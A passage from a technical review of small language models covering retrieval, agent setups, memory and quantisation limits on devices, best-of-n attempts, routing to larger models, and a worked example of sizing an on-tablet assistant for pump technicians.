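| Llama 3 8B | 83.0 | 86.4 | 89.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.9 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 77.6 | 85.3 | 91.4 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 |

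Traces gave every model its best results on the generated questions, but that test heavily favours them because GPT-4.1 had reasoned through the same questions, option by option. A retrieved trace could therefore reveal the answer even without its last line. The real exam is a fairer test because the traces were about other questions. There, passages raised scores by 6.7 points on average and traces by 11.3.

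Both Llama models did better on the exam with passages than with traces, although Gokdemir and colleagues write that traces gave every model its best accuracy. With traces, Llama 3 8B scored 12 points lower than it did unaided. The loss came from the 146 questions that need calculation, where its accuracy dropped from about 55% to about 20%. It may have copied numbers or methods from traces about different problems. On the other 189 questions, traces beat passages for all eight models. The trace scores are also slightly inflated because they use the best of three trace styles, chosen after the scores were known.

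The gains from adding passages do not follow model size. SmolLM3 3B more than doubled its exam score and overtook every larger model in the test, while TinyLlama improved but still scored a poor 31.9%. OLMo 7B, which can read only 2,048 tokens, lost 18 points when given passages, although TinyLlama gained with the same limit.

Traces can also help large models, so adding them does not necessarily close the gap between a small model and a large one. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) applies the method to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

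### One agent or several

In these experiments a separate program did the searching. An agent instead decides for itself when to use a tool, reads the result and continues. Wang and Brorsson (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, tested whether this helps small models with financial tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a headline, answering questions about a table or predicting bankruptcy. They ran 27 models, nearly all under 10B parameters, on 50 examples from each of 20 datasets, in three arrangements:

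- Alone, the model answered directly.
- As a single agent, it could use a calculator, Wikipedia search and web search, for at most five turns.
- As a team, one copy of the model acted as supervisor and passed each question to one of three specialist copies, which had different tools.

| | Alone | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a valid answer | 99.7% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| Quality gain over the model alone | 0 | 4.85 | 0.36 |
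| Time per question | 12.4 s | 23.3 s | 22.8 s |
| Tokens per question | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Energy per question (alone = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The paper does not report plain accuracy for each arrangement, and its quality gain is hard to interpret. For each dataset, Wang and Brorsson divide the improvement by the score of the model alone, then average the results. A rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2 and a rise from 1% to 11% counts as 10, so an average of 4.85 could come from a few datasets on which the models alone scored almost nothing. The averages do show that the single agent helped far more than the team.

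Wang and Brorsson also point out that the team used 71% less energy per token than the model alone. But it used so many more tokens that it needed almost twice as much energy per question (last row).

Most of the agents' failures were breakdowns. Single agents often ran out of prompt space as their reasoning and search results piled up. In the teams, supervisors failed to hand over a question or got stuck trying. Wang and Brorsson therefore recommend falling back on a direct answer when an agent fails.

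The best arrangement also depended on the task. Single agents did best on question answering, summaries and credit risk, while teams did best on bankruptcy prediction, often by a small margin. Models alone did well on sentiment and on finding names in text, where there is little to look up.

Using several agents helped Llama 3 8B far more in Steele and Katz's test, where each agent did one step of the problem, than in the financial study. There, a single specialist agent still had to solve the whole question, so the extra agents added a hand-off without making the reasoning easier.

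### Why help has its own threshold

To use outside help, a model needs to recognise what to look up, find the answer in the text it gets back, and ignore the rest, but very small models fail at all three.

**Recognising what to look up.** Gemma 3 270M could not run as an agent on most of the financial tasks. Larger models can run as agents, but Lee's test of Qwen3 showed that they still often pick the wrong tool at 4B. A developer can take this choice away from the model. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model to sort questions about research into four kinds, each with its own search method. For example, questions about an author's publications go to a database through prepared queries.

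**Reading the result.** Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar (2025), in *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor*, gave compressed SmolLM models biology questions from MMLU, with two passages from textbooks. The 135M models stayed below the chance level of 25%, and the 1.7B model fell from 41% to 33%. To find out why, the researchers put the correct answer itself into the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | SmolLM 135M | SmolLM2 135M | SmolLM2 1.7B |
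|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct option | 91.6% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| The same letter and two passages | 26.7% | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Wording of the correct option | 23.4% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| The same wording and two passages | 20.7% | 22.9% | 29.5% |

All three models could copy a letter, but the 135M models could not match the wording of the answer to the right option, which is about the simplest reading that retrieval requires. The 1.7B model made the match about half the time.

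**Ignoring the rest.** Two passages of 300 tokens each were enough to undo most of the help for the 135M models, and they cost the 1.7B model more than 20 points in both versions of the test. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found the same weakness up to 7B with open questions. Pandey first tested which questions each model could answer alone, then added text that contained the answer:

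| | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly correct, of the questions it could not answer alone | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Still correct, of the questions it could answer alone | too few to measure | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

Passages from an ordinary search had a net negative effect at every model size. Pandey concludes that models may need well over 7B parameters to use retrieved text reliably.

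These figures probably make small models look worse than they are. Pandey counted a passage as containing the answer if the right words appeared in it, so a text on Danish football that mentioned Denmark would qualify for a question about which country Jutland is in. The 7B model often replied that the text did not answer the question, and sometimes it may have been right. Exact-match scoring also rejected correct answers given within longer sentences, and accepting those would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

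Better text gave much better results. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) searched 22 million web pages, used a second model to pick the best passages and gave them to Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B. On a set of real Google queries, every model correctly answered 16% to 21% of the questions it had got wrong without the passages. When the passages contained the answer, larger and smaller models used it at only slightly different rates.

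Newer models also seem less easily distracted. When Alkiek and colleagues gave their five newer models random instructions instead of matching ones, the average MedQA score fell by only 2 points. Pandey's questions were open-ended and these were multiple choice, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Training can lower the threshold further. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 350M and 1B parameters trained on 3.1 million examples of questions with retrieved texts. Some examples left out the needed information to teach the models to decline to answer. The models first judge which sources are useful, then write an answer with word-for-word quotations. The paper reports that both models beat general models under 4B on two tests that require combining facts from several texts, and that they compete with Qwen2.5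 7B. These are the developers' own results, on the task the models were built for.

The smallest general model here that clearly benefited was Qwen3 0.6B, on web questions with good search. SmolLM models of 135M and 360M parameters gained nothing, but results from the 350M model by Langlais and colleagues suggest that this was largely due to their training.

### When retrieval is the better buy

One way to price retrieval is to compare a small model that has help with a larger one from the same family that has none. These are MedQA scores from the two versions of the instruction study:

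| Smaller model with instructions | Larger model alone |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B: 60% | Qwen3 4B: 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B: 67.6% | Qwen 3.5 4B: 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 E2B: 69.4% | Gemma 4 E4B: 71.2% |
| Qwen3 4B: 73% | Qwen3 14B: 73% |

At around 2B parameters, moving up one model size helps more than adding instructions. At 4B, adding instructions helps about as much as switching to a model three and a half times larger, but the model must then read roughly 2,500 extra tokens for every question.

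Ning and colleagues found a similar pattern when they enlarged the document collection. On the Google queries, Qwen3 0.6B needed six times as many documents to match the 1.7B model, whereas the 4B model needed only twice as many to match the 8B one. The larger model in each pair used only the original collection, though in practice it could use the bigger one too. With the full collection of 264 million documents, the scores were 25% at 0.6B, 35% at 4B and 38% at 14B. A larger model is therefore the better choice up to about 4B. Above that, better documents usually help more than additional parameters on questions of this kind.

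Retrieval is also the better choice when no affordable model would know the facts, as with a company's internal documents or anything that changed after training. Searching takes far less computation than writing the answer, but the index has to be stored. An uncompressed index of 22 million pages, with 1,024 32-bit numbers per page, would take about 90 GB.

A larger model is the better choice when the difficulty lies in the reasoning. The 8B models tested on Thai court cases answered poorly even with the correct sections of law in the prompt. Kelber and colleagues conclude that good retrieval partly makes up for a small model on research questions, but that size still matters for complex reasoning.

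Retrieval can also do harm when the model can already answer the question or the collection lacks the answer. In the later instruction study, the added text made more than a third of previously correct answers wrong when neither the passages nor the instructions contained the needed fact, and fewer than a tenth when both did. Some of the originally correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the gap is large enough to justify searching only when the model's confidence is low, if the developer can measure confidence reliably.

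## Choosing a size for a device or a service

Retrieved text and a larger model both take up memory, and on a phone or laptop memory usually sets the first limit. The weights need

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per weight / 8

A 3B model at 4 bits needs 1.5 GB and a 7B model needs 3.5 GB. At 16 bits, the 7B model needs 14 GB. Formats labelled "4-bit" average more than 4 bits per weight because they keep some weights at higher precision. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) gives about 4.8 bits per weight for Q4_K_M, a widely used format. That brings the 3B model to 1.8 GB and the 7B model to 4.2 GB.

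A model also needs working memory, mostly to cache intermediate results for every token it has read or written. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of layers. Qwen3 4B and 8B both have 36 layers, and each needs about 0.15 MB per token at 16-bit precision. A text of 8,000 tokens therefore takes 1.2 GB in either model, more than half the memory taken by the 4B model's weights at 4 bits.

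### What fits on a device in 2026

Lelièvre and colleagues add 25% to the size of the weights to allow for the cache and other overhead. They assume that a model can use half the memory of a phone or tablet and 85% of the memory of a graphics card. The laptop row in this table applies their tablet assumptions to 16 GB of memory.

| Device | Memory | Bits per weight | Largest model | Largest model at 4.8 bits |
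|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level phone | 4 GB | 4 | 3.2B | 2.7B |
| Premium phone or tablet | 12 GB | 4 | 9.6B | 8.0B |
| Laptop | 16 GB | 4 | 12.8B | 10.7B |
| Workstation graphics card | 32 GB | 8 | 21.8B | |

These limits assume that the user has closed other large applications. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic and describes a 7B model at 4 bits as feasible on a phone with 4 GB of memory. But the model's weights alone would fill that memory, leaving no room for the operating system.

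For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule uses total parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117B parameters, so the rule gives 73 GB at 4 bits, close to the published requirement of 80 GB.

Memory also limits speed. A dense model has to read all its weights to write each token, so its speed cannot exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists a bandwidth of 60 GB per second for the iPhone 16 Pro and 546 GB per second for a desktop computer with Apple's M4 Max chip. With 2 GB of weights, the phone can write at most 30 tokens a second and the desktop 273, and doubling the size of the weights halves both limits.

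### Fewer bits or fewer parameters

The same amount of memory can hold a small model at high precision or a larger one at low precision. Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2025), in *Bench360*, compared these options on 24 GB graphics cards, using three model families. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU, on answering questions about a passage (F1) and on turning a request into a database query.

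| Model | Bits | Size | MMLU | Passage questions | Database queries | Time per token (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 17.6 GB | 71.4 | 90.3 | 61.6 | 14 ms |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 17.4 GB | 74.2 | 90.7 | 65.7 | 20 ms |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 13.8 GB | 57.4 | 84.7 | 33.5 | 23 ms |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 | 13.5 GB | 57.4 | 91.6 | 52.8 | 26 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 14.5 GB | 68.8 | 87.1 | 56.5 | 9 ms |
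| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 15.9 GB | 76.9 | 88.5 | 55.0 | 21 ms |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4 | 18.4 GB | 79.4 | 88.9 | 68.1 | 24 ms |

With summarisation included as a fourth task, the larger model scored at least as high as the 16-bit model of its family in 15 of 16 comparisons. The gains in those 15 ranged from 0 to 19 points, but every larger model was slower and used more energy per token. Some of Mistral's gain probably comes from a newer training recipe. The 16-bit models are also a weak baseline, because storing them at 8 bits would have halved their memory use with little loss of accuracy.

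Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the loss from quantisation on eight Qwen3 and Gemma models. Scores fell by about 2.5 points when precision was cut from 16 bits to 8, and by about the same again from 8 to 4. On SuperGPQA, Qwen3 14B fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits, where it takes 7 GB. That is about the same score as Qwen3 4B at 16 bits, which takes 8 GB and scored 48.5%. The researchers conclude from this pair that size matters more than precision, but half a point on 10,000 questions is within the margin of error.

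Small models can fail completely when quantised below 4 bits. *SynConfRoute* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder 3B scored 64.4% at 16 bits, 64.7% at 4 bits and 0% at 2 bits on filling in missing lines of code. The paper recommends 8 bits for models under 3B.

### Several attempts from a compressed model

A user can also recover lost accuracy by letting a smaller or more compressed model try several times. Writing eight answers in parallel takes much less than eight times as long as writing one. On most hardware, reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single token, and the model reads its weights only once per step for all eight answers.

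In October 2026, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, gave smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models eight attempts at each programming problem and the 32B model one. A program ran each attempt on a few visible tests and picked one that passed, and hidden tests then decided whether it was correct. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Attempts | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
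|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 74.2 | 87.5 | 19.8 | 58.2 |
| 7B | 8 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 27.5 | 62.7 |
| 14B | 8 | 79.4 | 89.5 | 33.9 | 66.3 |
| 32B | 1 | 77.9 | 85.1 | 27.1 | 56.6 |

The 7B model matched or beat the 32B model on all four tests, ran 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast on a data-centre processor and used a peak of 21.6 GB of memory, compared with 73 GB. On Apple computers, which have less spare computing power, two to four attempts by a smaller model could still be faster than one by the 14B model. The comparison slightly favours the small models, because the 32B model would also improve with more attempts if the user could run them.

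The same study compressed a 27B Qwen3.6 model to one bit per weight, or roughly 3.4 GB. With two to four attempts, this version matched the 16-bit original's single-attempt accuracy on all four tests. It did far better than the 3B model, which collapsed at 2 bits. The 27B model has nine times as many weights over which to spread the compression error, and the compression methods probably differ too.

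When the models had to write their own tests, the gains shrank, and on BigCodeBench the tests often failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Questions about rare facts usually come with no test.

### How many real queries a local model can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to measure how much of everyday use small models could handle, which benchmarks do not show. They used about a million standalone questions. Nearly all were split evenly between real requests to ChatGPT and reasoning problems from NaturalReasoning, and about 38,500 came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They tested more than 20 models with at most 20B active parameters and reported that local models successfully answer 88.7% of the queries.

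The 88.7% figure counts a query as answered if at least one of the models got it right. To reach it, a user would need all the models and a way to tell which one was right on each query. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3% and needs a computer with about 80 GB of free memory. Among the Qwen3 models, the 4B version answered 49.3%, the 8B 57.5%, the 14B 59.5% and the 32B 69.5%.

As with pass@k, counting the best of many answers rewards guessing. On an MMLU-Pro question with ten options, 20 independent random guesses include the right answer 88% of the time. Real models make similar mistakes to one another, so the effect is smaller, but it helps explain why the local models together beat the best of three leading cloud models on three of the four sets of questions.

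The test for an adequate answer differed between the sets:

- On MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a program compared the chosen option with the answer key.
- On the reasoning problems, a language model compared the answer with a reference answer.
- On the ChatGPT requests, a language model compared the answer with one from Qwen3 235B, and a win or a tie counted as success.

The paper names GPT-4o as the judge in one place and Qwen3 235B in another. If Qwen3 235B was the judge, it compared other models' answers with its own. Either way, a success on a chat request means doing as well as the open model Qwen3 235B, and a tie between two wrong answers would count as one.

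Failures fall mostly on technical problems with one correct answer. The table gives the percentage of queries that at least one local model answered adequately:

| Field | Chat requests | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| Law | 98.6 | 69.0 |
| Computing and mathematics | 99.5 | 67.3 |
| Medicine (practitioners) | 98.1 | 66.3 |
| Life, physical and social sciences | 98.8 | 60.5 |
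| Business and finance | 97.8 | 55.3 |
| Architecture and engineering | 98.9 | 40.8 |
| All fields | 98.4 | 63.0 |

The last row conflicts with the main text, which gives 88.3% for the same reasoning problems. Using 63.0% instead would make the average over the four sets about 83%. The order of the fields is probably more reliable than the totals. In a smaller set of reasoning problems, about a sixth were too hard for any model in the study's difficulty ranking, and the 2025 local models solved only 5% of those.

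The result also covers only single questions. On GAIA, which tests an assistant's use of tools over several turns, the best model that ran on the Apple desktop completed 14% of 165 tasks, and the same model completed 16% on data-centre hardware. A model that answers most chat requests well can therefore be a poor agent.

Intelligence per watt, the efficiency measure in the paper's title, is accuracy divided by average power draw in watts. Like the Edge Score for network decisions, it can favour a poor model on low-power hardware. Qwen3 4B at 4 bits scored 38.0% on an iPhone while drawing 9.5 watts, and 44.5% on the desktop while drawing 240 watts. The paper reports that the phone had seven times the desktop's intelligence per watt, though its own figures imply about 22 times. However, the phone took 37 seconds per query, while the desktop took 3.5.

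Running a model locally does not in itself save energy. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre processor, got 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as an Apple desktop when each handled one query at a time. When the B200 handled 64 queries at once, its accuracy per joule rose by a factor of 11 to 20. The savings come from using a smaller model. In a simulated day of 80 million queries, a router that chose correctly 80% of the time used 64% less energy than sending everything to Qwen3 235B. The simulation assumed that every query the router misjudged went to the large model. In practice, a router can also send a query to a small model that answers it wrongly, and the error may go unnoticed.

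### A rule for passing requests on

Thangarajah and colleagues studied this problem for code completion, where a program can run the result and count the mistakes. They tested 29 models with 0.5B to 480B parameters. In the easier test, a model had to supply one missing line of a short Python function. The harder test, SAFIM, removes conditions, algorithm blocks or library calls from solutions to competition problems.

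| Test (Python) | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 3B | 32B | Qwen3-Coder 480B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing line | 12.0% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 72.3% |
| Control flow | 0.0% | 0.7% | 15.3% | 46.1% |
| Algorithm blocks | 0.9% | 23.1% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Library calls | 2.8% | 26.0% | 58.6% | 67.4% |

On single lines, the 3B model matched the 32B model and Qwen3-Coder 30B at 64.2%. The paper reports a 9.6-point gap on harder tasks, but that figure covers only algorithm blocks. The gap is 15 points on control flow and 33 on library calls, so a user who needs those can expect a much larger loss from choosing 3B.

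The jump from 1.5B to 3B may not be a capability threshold, because the 7B model of the same family scored only 54.0%. All models received the same chat-style instruction to return only the missing code, and some may have handled it badly. This probably also explains much of the 1.1% scored by StarCoder 1B, an older model trained to continue code but not to follow instructions. Its score is therefore weak evidence about what a 1B model can do.

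The rule for sending a request to the larger model has three steps:

1. The small model writes a completion, and the software averages the log-probabilities of its first three tokens as a measure of confidence. If this falls below a threshold, the request goes to the larger model.
2. If the confidence is high enough, a parser checks whether the program with the completion inserted is valid code. If it is not, the request goes to the larger model.
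3. Otherwise the user gets the small model's completion.

To set the threshold, the developer tries different values on at least 50 tasks with known answers and keeps the best. On the single-line test, with the 3B model on the developer's machine and the 480B model on a company server, the best threshold was 0.7. The remaining 833 tasks then divided as follows:

| | Tasks | Correct | Share correct |
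|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the 3B model | 486 | 397 | 82% |
| Passed to the 480B model | 347 | about 260 | 75% |
| All | 833 | about 657 | 78.9% |

The 3B model alone scored 63.3% on these tasks, and the 480B model scored 71.5%. Using only the confidence step gave 72.5%. The parser caught 77 of the small model's confident completions that were not valid code, and it never rejected a correct one. Another 89 wrong completions were both confident and valid code, so the rule let them through.

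Surprisingly, the combination beats the 480B model by 7 points. Thangarajah and colleagues found that the large model often indented simple lines wrongly, for instance by eight spaces where the function needed four, while the small model got these right. A better clean-up program might therefore raise the 480B model's score and reduce the advantage. The rule would still reduce the server's load, since the server received only 42% of requests.

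On SAFIM, the rule sent the server nearly everything in the categories where the 3B model almost always failed. In C++, all 52 of the model's library calls were invalid and went to the server. The parser helped least on algorithm blocks, adding 0.4 to 2 points, because most of the wrong answers there were syntactically valid code.

### A worked example: an assistant for pump technicians

Suppose a company repairs water pumps in rural areas and wants an assistant that runs on a tablet with 12 GB of memory. A typical request is: "The bearing on the pump at site 14 is at 82 °C. Can it keep running?" The assistant has to do three things:

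- recall the temperature limit for that model of pump, which is a rare fact
- make a two-step decision: compare the reading with the limit, and if it is too high, choose between shutting the pump down and reducing its load, depending on whether the site has a second pump
- write a valid tool call that files the right work order

The company decides that getting 90% of requests right in all three respects is enough, because a technician confirms each work order before acting on it. If the three parts fail independently, each has to be right about 96.5% of the time.

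**Testing sizes.** The company collects past requests with known answers and runs five Qwen3 models on them. It tests the decision with the correct limit in the prompt, so that a forgotten fact does not count twice. The accuracies are invented but follow the pattern of the experiments: factual accuracy improves slowly with size, tool-call accuracy is good even in small models, and decision accuracy falls between the two. The memory column assumes 4.8 bits per weight and the 25% allowance.

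| Model | Memory | Rare fact | Tool call | Decision | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.5 GB | 3% | 70% | 35% | 1% |
| 1.7B | 1.3 GB | 8% | 85% | 60% | 4% |
| 4B | 3.0 GB | 20% | 95% | 80% | 15% |
| 8B | 6.0 GB | 35% | 97% | 88% | 30% |
| 14B | 10.5 GB | 42% | 98% | 91% | 37% |

The tablet has about 6 GB available for a model, which rules out the 14B model. That model would not solve the problem anyway, since it still gets most of the facts wrong.

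**Choosing a remedy for each weakness.** The temperature limits are in the manufacturers' manuals, so the company stores the manuals on the tablet and retrieves the relevant page. For the tool call it adds a filter that allows only valid output, and for the decision it fine-tunes the models on a few thousand worked cases. Fine-tuning suits the decision because the same procedure applies to every pump, whereas the limits differ from pump to pump and change when a manufacturer revises a manual. Suppose the new results are:

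| Model | Rare fact, with retrieval | Tool call, with filter | Decision, fine-tuned | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 82% | 97% | 78% | 62% |
| 4B | 92% | 99% | 92% | 84% |
| 8B | 94% | 99% | 94% | 87.5% |

The 8B model is closest to the target, though neither it nor the 4B model reaches 90%. The 8B model fills the available memory, and with a memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second it could generate at most about 12 tokens a second. The 4B model would be twice as fast.

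**Passing some requests on.** The company also has a 32B model on a server at its office, with the same manuals. The tablet passes a request on if the model's confidence is low, if the limit it quotes does not appear on the retrieved page, or if the site number in the tool call does not exist. The expected error is then

error = share kept × error on kept requests + share passed on × error on passed requests

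Suppose that these checks pass on 20% of requests and that 60% of the tablet's wrong answers are among them. The server's model gets 8% of all requests wrong but 20% of these, because they are harder than average. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | 4B on the tablet | 8B on the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers without routing | 162 | 125 |
| Wrong answers among the 800 kept | 65 | 50 |
| Server's wrong answers on the 200 passed on | 40 | 40 |
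| Wrong answers with routing | 105 | 90 |
| Expected error | 10.5% | 9.0% |

The 8B model with routing meets the target and the 4B model narrowly misses it. The checks that decide which requests go to the server matter more than the server. If the tablet with the 8B model passed on a random 20% of requests, the expected error would fall only from 12.5% to 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 11.6%.

Rural sites often have no signal, however. Suppose 60 of the 200 requests that should go to the server (30%) cannot reach it. If the tablet shows its own answers to those 60, about 23 will be wrong. The server will get another 28 wrong among the 140 requests it receives, so the total number of wrong answers rises from 90 to about 101 and the system misses its target. If the tablet instead tells the technician to phone the office, 6% of requests get no immediate answer and 78 of the other 940 (8.3%) are wrong.

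The last step is to test the complete system on requests not used for fine-tuning or setting the thresholds. With 400 requests, a measured error rate of 9% has a margin of 2.8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be above the 10% limit. Showing that the system meets the limit would take about 3,100 requests. A company without that many can choose a configuration with an error rate further below the limit, or start with a trial in which technicians record every mistake.
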